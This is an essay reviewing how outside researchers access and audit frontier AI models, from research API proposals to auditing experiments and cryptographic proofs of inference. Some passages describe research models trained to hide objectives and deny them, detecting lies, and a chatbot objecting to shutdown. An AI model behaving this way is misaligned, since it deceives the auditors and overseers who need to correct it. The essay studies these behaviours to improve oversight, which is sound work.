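These are good arguments about the use of AI in society, but they do little to address the complaints of GPT-4's critics. A scientist who wants to check a benchmark score lacks the freedom to run and inspect the model, and does not need power over other users. Publishing the weights would let scientists run and inspect the model without asking anyone's permission.

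Shevlane's case depends on the outside rules, and when OpenAI released GPT-4, the board that Liang and colleagues had proposed was still only an idea. Without such a body, the developer chooses who checks its claims, how much they can examine and when their access ends. Shevlane's reply shows that structured access could work without leaving all these choices to the developer, but it gives no reason to trust structured access when the developer still makes them all.

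Harrington and Vermeulen looked at how developers had used this power by 2024 and found that companies could favour research that matched their own priorities or threatened them less commercially. Anthropic, for example, donated model access for ten researchers to the National AI Research Resource pilot, a US government scheme. The access was for climate projects, and Anthropic ruled out evaluations of its model Claude. Harrington and Vermeulen also cite Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who found that applicants had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped them get into its programmes. The companies' selection processes were too opaque for outsiders to tell whether any company had turned away a critic to protect itself.

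They recommend an independent body to select researchers and authorise their access, if necessary by law. They base this on Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request data from very large online platforms. A platform can refuse only if it does not have the data, or if sharing it would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information. For AI models, a lot would depend on how a regulator read the confidentiality exception, because a developer could try to apply it to nearly everything OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report.

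The EU has since supplied part of what Shevlane's reply needed. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commits the companies that sign it to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internal components and to versions without safety measures. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) point out in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that "sufficient access" remains ambiguous, and they do not try to define it themselves. A company and an evaluator can therefore both cite the code and still disagree about what the evaluator should see.

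### Copying, leaks and theft

Developers object that every form of outside access creates a way to lose the model, and several cases support their concern. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its models on answers it collected by automatically querying OpenAI's. Nicholas Carlini and other researchers have shown that outsiders can extract part of a commercial language model. Solaiman recounts that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. US prosecutors have also charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres.

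Hurel and colleagues collected several of these cases for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Few of them are evidence against the kind of access Shevlane favoured. The DeepSeek allegation concerns OpenAI's commercial API, so refusing access to academics would not have prevented the alleged conduct. The Google case involves an employee. Only the LLaMA leak began with access for researchers, and Meta had given them the weights, which cloud-based structured access is meant to avoid. Solaiman likewise considers it unreliable to restrict a downloadable model to selected people, since researchers share things with one another.

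RUSI's answer is to match the safeguards to the kind of access. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including some from AI companies. They then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security risk. This is part of the resulting matrix, with a dash where they gave no rating:

| What the outsider gets | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
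|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Sight of weights and internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Power to change the weights | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |

"High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access. The suggested safeguards against theft include secure hardware that nobody can export the weights from, session logs, security screening of the evaluators' staff, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. Another suggestion is credentials that expire automatically, since a stolen or forgotten login makes every other risk worse.

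The ratings suggest that developers have little security reason to refuse some requests. Query access scores "high" for bypassing safeguards, but any paying customer of a public model already has it, so giving it to academics adds little risk. The security objection is much stronger for the power to change weights, which Hurel and colleagues consider the riskiest kind of access. It also applies to some extent to training data, because they regard a developer's methods and data pipelines as the blueprint for rebuilding its model. They do not, though, rate a written description of the data separately from the data itself.

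Some of the safeguards weaken independent checking, a problem the RUSI paper barely discusses. A developer that reviews logs of each session knows which tests an outsider is running and could train the next model to pass them. Evaluators would also have to tell the developer about any dangerous dual-use ability within a set number of hours. This is sensible when the finding is a recipe for a weapon, but it gives the developer time to prepare its response before the public hears anything.

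The ratings are expert judgements. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, which has an interest in how much outsiders can see, supported the project, though the paper states that its views are not necessarily Google's. I would put more weight on the general approach than on any single rating, because the approach gives researchers grounds to ask which risk a refusal is meant to prevent and whether a narrower safeguard would be enough.

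### What the research programmes offered

In practice, most researchers got discounted API access. Harrington and Vermeulen compared six developers in 2024 and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had programmes giving researchers free or subsidised use of their APIs. Google and Midjourney had none, and the study is inconsistent about whether Inflection did. OpenAI took four to six weeks to process an application and did not reply to unsuccessful applicants. Anthropic gave $1,000 in credits for its standard models, but participants could not fine-tune them and had no exemption from its usage policy. The lack of an exemption is awkward for safety research, which often consists of trying to make a model break the policy.

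Credits matter to a university group because a proper evaluation may need very many queries. They also help people repeat a result while the model is still available. But they pay for the same access that commercial customers have, so they don't help a researcher interpret a score or test a claim about how the developer built the model. No leading developer in the study gave outsiders access to its training data.

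A few people got more access. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* states that the company had given selected researchers access to Claude since 2022, before it sold the model. OpenAI recruited outside experts for its Red Teaming Network and occasionally offered them base models, which lacked some of the safety training. These arrangements came closer to the deeper access Shevlane described for approved researchers, but each company picked the participants. Harrington and Vermeulen also report that developers expected strict confidentiality from outsiders who tested models before release.

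The standard programmes have changed little since. OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months, for any of its publicly available models, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, which it was still updating in 2026. It reopened applications in February 2025 and said it was particularly interested in researchers with limited money and institutional support. Anthropic says on its help pages that it cannot extend its programme to nonpublic or experimental models. That rules out unreleased checkpoints, which Shevlane had suggested sharing four years earlier.

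OpenAI has built something like his special logins for cybersecurity. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026, vets researchers in the field and then lets them use more permissive models. But the programme is meant to speed up their defensive work, and it does not cover other kinds of evaluation.

In July 2026 OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* announced the largest offer so far, free use of its frontier models for 100,000 researchers at selected institutions. R&D World, a trade publication, lists it separately from the credits programme and describes it as model access, training and hands-on support for scientific work. Shevlane had hoped that academics would stop trying to build large models and study the ones industry had built. This programme gives them access on a scale he did not discuss, but mainly so that they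 can use the models to study other things.

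## How much access does an outside researcher need?

Shevlane argued that outsiders could study a model without holding a copy, but left open which parts of it they would need to reach. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (October 2023), Bucknall and Trager looked for the least access a developer could grant that would still make a given piece of safety research possible. They listed the kinds of access, tallied which ones published papers had used, and interviewed 12 researchers. They concluded that the access needed depends heavily on the research. An API is often enough for measuring what a model does, but studying how it works requires nearly full access.

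### Five kinds of access

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes an input. Unlike the model's weights, they change from one input to the next. A token is the unit of text a language model takes in and produces, usually a short word or part of a longer one.

The last column of this table covers the commercial APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Kind of access | What it allows | Example | On offer in August 2023? |
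|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Sending prompts from a program and reading the answers, sometimes with the probability of each token | Ask one question 1,000 times and count the refusals | Yes, but only OpenAI showed probabilities |
| Fine-tuning | Training the model further | Train it on a few harmful answers and see whether it stops refusing | Only from OpenAI, for base GPT-3 models |
| Inspecting | Reading the weights, or the activations for a given input | Train a small classifier to tell from the activations whether a statement is true | No |
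| Modifying | Changing weights or activations while the model runs | Set one component to zero and see which ability suffers | No |
| Background information | Training data, earlier versions, related models, facts about the design | Search the training data for a test question | Only related models, from OpenAI and Anthropic |

Bucknall and Trager divide these five kinds into 19 narrower forms, and the three companies between them offered five.

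A researcher can switch off part of a model without seeing the numbers in it, so a developer could allow some experiments on a model's internals without showing them to anyone. The interviewees disagreed about the limits of this approach. One thought it could work for the parts of a model that researchers already understand well. Another pointed out that even these experiments would reveal the number and kind of layers in the model.

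### What 66 safety papers used

To see what access researchers used in practice, Bucknall and Trager collected safety papers published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, then added relevant papers that cited them. They sorted the resulting 66 papers by where the researchers worked and how those researchers had accessed the model.

| Researchers' main affiliation | Own internal model | API | Open model | Mixture | Total |
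|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 37 |
| University | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Both | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 32 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 66 |

Company staff mostly studied their own employer's models. Academics mostly studied open models, and only one of their 18 papers relied on internal access.

The access researchers used also depended on their subject. None of the 19 papers on alignment (making models behave as people intend) used an API at all. Eleven used internal models and eight used open ones. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning, which the APIs of the time barely allowed. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, relied on an API alone. Six papers did, and five of those were evaluations, meaning tests of a model's abilities or safety.

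These counts don't describe the whole field. The search started from five organisations outside academia, so it was bound to find a lot of company research. It also ended on 7 April 2023, less than a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, so it mostly covers work on earlier models. The counts also can't show what access researchers needed, because they only record what researchers used. An academic who wanted to fine-tune GPT-4 and couldn't would appear in the table as a user of open models, or not at all.

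### What the researchers said they were missing

The interviews partly fill that gap. Six of the 12 interviewees worked at universities, four at AI companies, and two were academics on sabbatical at companies. Six worked on alignment, four on evaluations and two on interpretability. With so few interviewees, the interviews are better evidence of what kinds of problem existed than of how common each was.

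Seven interviewees, all primarily academics, said access decided which projects they took on. One wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour and would have had to drop the project without a practical way to fine-tune. The largest open models were no substitute because fine-tuning them was too expensive and complicated.

Other projects failed because open models were too weak. One researcher wanted to know how models handle variables, for example when a user says X will stand for sunflowers and then keeps talking about X. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large open models struggled, and the researcher wondered whether it was worth studying the mechanism in a model that couldn't do the task. This is probably less of a problem now, since several of the 2026 experiments described below use open models with around 70 billion parameters.

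People who worked on evaluations were more content. One said there was still "lots of low-hanging fruit" in studying inputs and outputs alone. They complained about cost, because a statistically solid result can take a very large number of queries.

The two groups also differed on how much a model's internals mattered to them. Evaluators said that most of their tests would carry over to a language model with a different design. Interpretability researchers wanted to see and change everything, but several interviewees admitted that their field had little to offer yet. One was fairly sure that no existing method could support confident claims about safety.

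### Tracing a worrying behaviour

Eight interviewees complained that they didn't know enough about the models they were testing. One interviewee had in mind a paper reporting that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had made models more inclined to object to being shut down. RLHF is a form of fine-tuning that pushes a model towards answers that people rate highly.

**Sampling** would show how often the chatbot objects and which wordings provoke it. A thousand attempts will produce about ten objections, give or take three, if it objects 1% of the time, but probably none if it objects once in a million times. Token probabilities help because the tester can read off how likely the model is to begin an answer in a certain way without waiting for it to happen. However, OpenAI's API showed only the five most likely tokens at each step, so a rare opening would usually not have appeared.

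**Training data** would help show whether the chatbot was copying. The interviewee described the problem as not knowing whether a behaviour is "just something from the data" or "a worrying generalisation". If the fine-tuning examples include assistants that protest against being shut down, the developer can remove them. If they don't, the model learned the behaviour from something else, which is more troubling because nobody knows what other behaviours came with it. The much larger body of text from the first stage of training would be less conclusive, because it almost certainly contains stories about computers that resist being switched off, and finding one wouldn't prove that it caused the behaviour.

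**Model families** are sets of models that differ in a known way, such as size or amount of fine-tuning. If the chatbot objects to shutdown only after RLHF, that step is the likely cause. If only the largest version objects, the next, larger model may well object too. The comparison works only if the versions differ in one respect. Jerry Wei and colleagues left out a comparison of GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, because they couldn't tell whether that training was the only difference, or even whether the two had started from the same base model.

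Researchers who lack this information have to guess. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, published in November 2022 under the name janus, explained a model's odd behaviour by assuming that OpenAI had trained it with RLHF. Bucknall and Trager recount that several credible sources then told janus that OpenAI had not. Anyone could still see the behaviour by sampling the model, but the explanations no longer applied.

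### The research API

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API", a service for outside researchers with features the commercial ones lacked:

- **Model information:** which model is answering, roughly how large it is, how the developer fine-tuned it and what data it learned from.
- **Probabilities and sampling methods:** the model's score for each possible next token, and a choice of how the system picks one.
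- **Stable versions:** old models that stay available after newer ones come out.
- **Fine-tuning:** at least on a researcher's own examples, with an explanation of the method the service uses.
- **Model families:** versions that differ in size or in fine-tuning.

Stable versions would let outsiders repeat results, which they struggled to do after OpenAI withdrew Codex. Information about models and access to model families would help them interpret those results. Bucknall and Trager left inspecting and modifying models off the list because they thought a model's internals were too sensitive to share and the methods for studying them too immature to justify the risk. A researcher with full access to a model's activations can approximately reconstruct its weights, so giving that access is close to giving away the model.

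They also wanted to give more sensitive access only to more trusted researchers, perhaps under confidentiality agreements. Only the most trusted would learn a model's size and training data, and they would have to promise not to share those details. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that this could limit what researchers publish. In the shutdown example, a researcher might discover that the behaviour came from the fine-tuning data and be unable to say so. The proposal would help outsiders understand a model, but it could easily fail the report test.

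This caution stems from concern about proliferation, the spread of dangerous abilities to more developers. Bucknall and Trager worry that disclosing even a model's size could spur rivals by giving them a target. They suggest that relative sizes might be enough for some research. That seems a reasonable compromise for studying how abilities grow with scale, but it would not help anyone check a claim about training costs or emissions.

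No developer seems to have put all the proposed access arrangements in place. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators are often still restricted to black-box access and get days rather than weeks to do their work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe access to model internals, training data and internal test results as "highly limited".

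"Black-box" access can now mean more than the access a customer gets. Charnock and colleagues include versions of a model that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to switch off the filters around it. They also include the model's chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes before it answers, which is not on Bucknall and Trager's list. Seeing the chain of thought can help a tester tell whether a model is unable to do a dangerous task or is declining to do it.

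### The case against black-box audits

Bucknall and Trager concluded that sampling was enough for many evaluations in 2023, though perhaps not for later ones. But three months later, Casper, Kolt and colleagues, including Bucknall, reviewed existing research and argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who see only inputs and outputs miss too much.

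Their main argument is that a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. Failures that depend on an unusual trigger are easy to miss, and a finite number of good answers can't guarantee that the next one will be good.

White-box access lets an auditor search for failures with less guesswork. An auditor who has the weights can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output, and use them to find inputs that make the model fail. Some of these inputs look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, and a few harmful examples may be enough to restore suppressed abilities.

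Casper and colleagues cite attacks that researchers developed on open models and then used successfully on GPT-4 and Claude 2. These attacks show that gradients are useful, but also that an outsider can get some of the benefit without the developer's permission by working on an open model.

Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. These materials are close to Bucknall and Trager's background information. Having them would let auditors focus on risks the developer hadn't tested.

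Casper and colleagues overstate what white-box access would show in one of their examples, in which an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it doesn't. With white-box access, the auditor could train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether the user had said they were conservative or liberal. They argue that if the classifier failed, this would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics. But a capable model has to keep track of what the user has said to hold a conversation, so the classifier would nearly always succeed, even on a model that never panders. If it did fail, a better classifier might still succeed.

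A practising auditor replied to the paper in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). The auditor argued that an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and that the engineers who will fix it should find out why. On this view, if a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, an auditor has no reason to care about its reasoning. The auditor also rejected the complaint about guesswork, because audits of this kind use records of how a system has treated real people.

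This works well for hiring software or a medical algorithm with years of decisions on file. It doesn't work as well for a frontier model before release, which has no such record. It is also weaker for dangers that a single failure could cause, because passing most of the time isn't enough.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, called black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and left open when auditors need more. They saw an advantage in black-box audits because the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. That holds only if the developer gives the auditor the same system and the same answers that everyone else gets.

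### Looking for hidden objectives

Researchers have since tested the value of access with an auditing game, in which they train a model to have a hidden behaviour and then see who can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with teams that had different kinds of access. According to the summary in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the team limited to API access did not.

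This result supports Casper and colleagues, but it doesn't show which kind of access made the difference, because the successful team had both weights and data. A developer willing to share only one of these would learn little from the result. The outcome of a contest between a few teams also depends a lot on who is in them.

A larger experiment points the other way. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country, and trained it not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if one was right.

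With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its three best tools were all black-box, and in each, a second AI model wrote varied prompts for the agent to use. The most successful tool made the target continue plain text instead of answering as a chatbot, and raised the success rate to 58.0%.

White-box tools helped much less, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models where they helped at all. They made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and a tool meant to push the target towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

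The agent may be part of the reason. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up the right evidence and still not help, because the agent used the tool too little, couldn't pick out the useful evidence or failed to draw the right conclusion. Human experts or a stronger agent might do better with the same tools. AuditBench also didn't give the agent the target's training data, which the successful team in the 2025 game had.

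How researchers build the test models also matters. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models from two other collections and found that training a model to have a hidden behaviour often damages it in other ways. The logit lens is an interpretability tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. Across 19 models in one collection, it tended to work better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). White-box tools may therefore look worse in these experiments than they would on an undamaged model.

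The error can also go in the other direction, because narrow training sometimes leaves obvious traces in a model's activations that make the hidden behaviour unrealistically easy to read. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that nobody knows whether success in finding behaviours that researchers planted carries over to ones that arise naturally.

### Can data and computing power replace access?

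In a November 2026 study, Goyal and colleagues varied three things together: how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it had. Earlier studies had mostly varied access alone. In each experiment the auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to do the audit.

They chose three tasks:

1. **Measuring a fairness gap.** The probe estimated how differently a model treats two groups on average. As a formula, the gap is |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|, where f(x) is the model's prediction for person x, A marks the person's group, and E stands for the average.
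2. **Detecting manipulation.** A dishonest developer takes the auditor's question but sends back the model's response to a different one. The probe had to spot the swap.
3. **Detecting lies.** The probe had to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. In the training examples, a hidden instruction had sometimes told the model to deceive the user.

Goyal and colleagues scored the first task by the average error of the estimate. For the other two they used AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen bad response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

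| Task | Models audited | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Manipulation | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rises from about 0.50 by roughly 0.19 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little, beyond the smallest probes |
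| Lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | First visible internal layer adds 0.13 | Adds 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

The fairness result is unsurprising because the gap is a property of a model's outputs, so the natural way to measure it is to look at more outputs. The result supports mathbabe's view of discrimination audits.

In the manipulation task, a probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it made. The developer had chosen the false response to look plausible. The probe needed at least the model's raw score to detect the swap, and it did better still with access to the internal layers. Cen and Alur's assurance about black-box audits fails in this situation, and Cen is an author of both papers.

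Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can be "fungible", meaning that an auditor can make up for less of one with more of another. Their best evidence is lie detection. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations and no view of the model's internals, and 0.92 with only 100 examples and one internal layer. The extra data almost made up for the missing layer, and for the Mistral model it could do so completely. The highest score, 0.98, required both the extra data and the internal layer.

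The other two tasks give the idea less support. Access added so little in the fairness gap task that there was hardly anything to replace. In the manipulation task, nothing could replace access when the auditor saw only predictions. Computing power in particular was a poor substitute for access in both detection tasks. However, these experiments defined computing power only as the size of a probe with at most 200,000 parameters, so they show little about what an auditor could do with a budget for large-scale searches or fine-tuning.

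An auditor would also struggle to copy the method. To train the lie detector, Goyal and colleagues needed replies they already knew were lies. For the manipulation task, they had to train the probe on about a thousand other models whose internals they could see. They acknowledge that their procedure is for researchers in a controlled setting, who can then advise auditors on what to ask for.

### Where the findings conflict

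AuditBench seems to support Bucknall and Trager's caution about internals, but the lie-detection experiment by Goyal and colleagues suggests that it is too strict. In AuditBench, varied prompts beat every white-box tool. In the lie-detection experiment, activations from a single layer helped slightly more than 2,900 extra examples did. A difference between the tasks may explain this. The AuditBench agent had to work out what was wrong with a model without knowing the 14 possible answers in advance, while the lie detector had a single yes-or-no question and plenty of labelled examples to learn from. Activations seem to be more useful to someone who already knows what to look for.

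Goyal and colleagues' tests on new kinds of lie fit this explanation. With full access and the most data, their probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had been trained on but only 0.67 on others. When models changed their answers under pressure from those they gave under neutral conditions, the Llama and Mistral probes did no better than chance, and more access to the model made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned to recognise the instruction to lie, or something else peculiar to the training examples. Casper and colleagues had hoped that examining a model's internals would support stronger assurances than examining its outputs. So far that holds for lies that resemble known ones, but auditors are usually more worried about other kinds.

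The layers that helped also varied by model and task, so a rule based on one model or one task could easily give an auditor the wrong layer. For lie detection, nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, which suggests that a developer could satisfy an auditor by sharing only that layer. But Mistral's deeper layers kept adding information, and in the manipulation task the layer closest to the input also helped.

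More queries are the easiest of these resources to provide, and API credits already pay for them. They would help most with questions about average behaviour, such as fairness. They would help the researcher in the shutdown example much less, because that researcher can already see the behaviour and wants to know where it came from.

That researcher needs the training data, as did several of GPT-4's critics, and access to data is what we learn least about from the experiments. The 2025 auditing game provided data and weights together, AuditBench left data out, and Goyal and colleagues list it as future work. An auditing game that gave one team only the weights and another only the data would be a fairly direct way to find out how much each helps.

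## Can a developer prove a claim about a model without revealing the model?

An auditor with extensive access can still be fooled, because the model on the developer's server may not be the one the developer made its claims about. Shevlane's proposal that developers run outsiders' analysis programs has this weakness, and so does an ordinary API. By late 2026, cryptographers could prove that a single answer came from a specific model with 400 billion parameters, and Google had let outsiders test one of its closed models inside sealed hardware. Proving what data went into a model is harder, and the best-known method still requires the developer to show the auditor nearly everything.

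### Sending the test to the model

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, published a procedure for remote audits in 2023. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains it with a tutorial based on PySyft, the organisation's open-source library:

1. The developer loads the real material onto a server it controls, together with a mock copy that has the same structure but invented values.
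2. The auditor downloads the mock copy and uses it to write and test the audit code.
3. The auditor submits the code, and the developer reads it and approves or refuses it.
4. The code runs on the real material, and the auditor downloads only the result.

The tutorial uses a log of prompts and answers from GPT-2, and its code measures how toxic the answers are. In this setup the auditor can ask almost any question if the developer agrees, whereas an ordinary API limits researchers to questions its designers foresaw.

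The procedure in the tutorial still requires the auditor to trust the developer. The developer runs the code and sees the result before passing it on, so it could withhold an embarrassing number or send a different one. The tutorial uses the simplest of five increasingly strong setups that OpenMined planned, and OpenMined acknowledged that in this setup the auditor has to trust that the material is genuine.

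*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) had already compared outside scrutiny of a model to federated learning, in which the training program is sent to the data and the data stays where it is. In a federated evaluation, the auditor sends a test to the model and gets back only the score. For the auditor to believe the score, the developer would still have to prove which version of the model it had used and that it had run exactly the code the auditor sent.

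Bluemke and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a driving licence. A barman only needs to know that a customer is old enough, but has to look at the whole card, because a date of birth cut out of it would prove nothing. Cryptography can in principle prove that one fact without revealing the rest of the card. They also suggested that several parties, such as funders or groups representing vulnerable people, could share the power to approve a study. This would weaken the developer's veto, but only if the developer agreed to share that power.

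Companies have used remote audits on a small scale. The Christchurch Call, an initiative involving governments and technology companies, paid for a trial on recommender systems, the programs that choose what users see. According to *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, the audit software was running at Dailymotion and LinkedIn when the trial ended in November 2023, and four outside researchers had access. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes an evaluator who used mock data to write queries about a language model's private training data. Such access comes close to what Emily Bender and Ben Schmidt wanted from OpenAI, although an evaluator who can't browse the data has to know what to look for.

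### Checking a record of training

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) studied how to check whether a developer's description of its training data is true. Their method relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that gives the same string.

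Before training, the developer hashes every document d₁, d₂, … in the dataset, joins the hashes together with a random number r of its own, and hashes the result:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, r)

The seed fixes the model's random starting weights and the order of the documents. If the developer later changes one document in its account of the training, the seed changes, and the order it implies no longer matches the order used in training. The developer also can't choose convenient starting weights or write documents that push the model in a chosen direction at a chosen point in training.

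After training, the developer gives the verifier a transcript consisting of the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved along the way. The verifier first uses the fact that a model briefly predicts text better just after training on it. For a document d and weights W, the measure is

M(d, W) = average error on held-out text − error on d

and it should jump at the checkpoint that follows d's place in the order. Testing 1% of the documents is enough to see the pattern. The verifier then picks suspicious stretches of training and re-runs them. Differences between chips mean the weights will never match exactly, so the verifier checks that they land close enough.

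| Cheat | What gives it away | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the start of one training run to the end of another | The weights jump, and the model shows no trace of the earlier data | Yes |
| Inventing checkpoints by blending real ones | No jump in M for the claimed data | Yes |
| Claiming data the model never saw | Too few documents show the jump | Flagged in tests, then confirmed by re-running |
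| Training on extra, undeclared data | The weights move too far, and a re-run ends up somewhere else | Not if the amount is modest and in a few places |
| Making small edits to the weights to plant a hidden behaviour | Nothing | No |

Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and checked the memory effect on published models of up to a billion parameters. They reported that verification takes 1.3% as much computation as the original training run. That figure covers the hashes and the memory tests but not re-running training, which the verifier needs to do to confirm that a developer used undeclared data. The memory tests can't find such data because the verifier doesn't know which documents to try.

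Gary Marcus could have used an accurate training transcript for GPT-4 to check whether a given puzzle was in the training data. But a dishonest developer could have left the puzzles out of the transcript. A few thousand exam questions are a tiny part of a modern training set, and Choi and colleagues say their method does not address small additions of data. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to finish training GPT-4, because the training examples don't exist in advance.

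The verifier must also see the data, weights and code, and own hardware that can repeat parts of the run. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. A newer project, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), uses cryptography to hide the weights from the auditor. But it proves that a fixed set of weights gives a claimed value on a set of evaluation texts, which is closer to proving a test score than to proving which documents the developer used.

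### Tying an answer to one model

A developer can commit itself to one model by hashing the model file and printing the hash in its technical report. The hash reveals practically nothing about the weights, but the developer can no longer swap in another model unnoticed, because the other file would have a different hash.

The developer then claims that this model got 86 out of 100 questions right. An auditor who had the file could hash it, run it on the questions and count the correct answers. For everyone else, the developer can produce a cryptographic proof that a file whose hash begins 7c1e gives these answers when run on these 100 questions. Anyone can then compare the answers with the key. If the proof is zero-knowledge, anyone who checks it learns that the statement is true and nothing more about the weights.

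Someone can check a calculation without repeating it. Running a language model mostly involves multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose the weights are the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the inputs are the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the developer reports the product as (19, 22) and (43, 50). The auditor picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, multiplies the first column of the reported product by 1 and the second by 10, and adds them, which gives 19 + 220 = 239 and 43 + 500 = 543. Doing the same to the inputs gives 65 and 87, and multiplying those by the weights gives 239 and 543 again. If the developer had written 23 instead of 22, the first total would have been 249, which doesn't match.

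With large tables, this check takes far less work than redoing the multiplication, and a false answer will almost certainly fail it if the developer doesn't know the random numbers beforehand. Real proof systems are more elaborate. The developer does the part that involves the weights, and its earlier commitment stops it from making up weights to fit its answer.

A proof like this would have confirmed that GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU came from one fixed model. It would have ruled out fabrication, but that wasn't the main worry of Marcus, Schmidt or Bender. The proof would be equally valid if the model had memorised the questions. Likewise, a proof that a model refused 1,000 dangerous requests wouldn't show that the requests were well chosen.

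Developers can also choose which results to prove. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that one leading lab tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking site, and published the best score. The lab could have provided a valid proof for each of the 27 scores. An auditor can limit this selection by making the developer commit to a model before seeing the questions, but only if the auditor sets the terms.

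A proof helps when a developer retires a model. For example, anyone could still check a proof that one of the 2023 versions of GPT-4 had given a particular answer.

### What proofs cost

Proofs of this kind used to be practical only for small models. The table gives figures for four systems. Most of the figures come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes one of the systems and compares it with the other three. Anthropic released FlashProve the same month (*Progress on provable inference for large language models*, Anthropic, 2026). Pogorelec (2026) gives its overhead in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

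| System | Largest model | Cost of a proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per inference | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on a CPU | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU; 41 to 50 times as long as running the model | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens on one GPU, in batches; 70 to 95 times ordinary inference | Yes |

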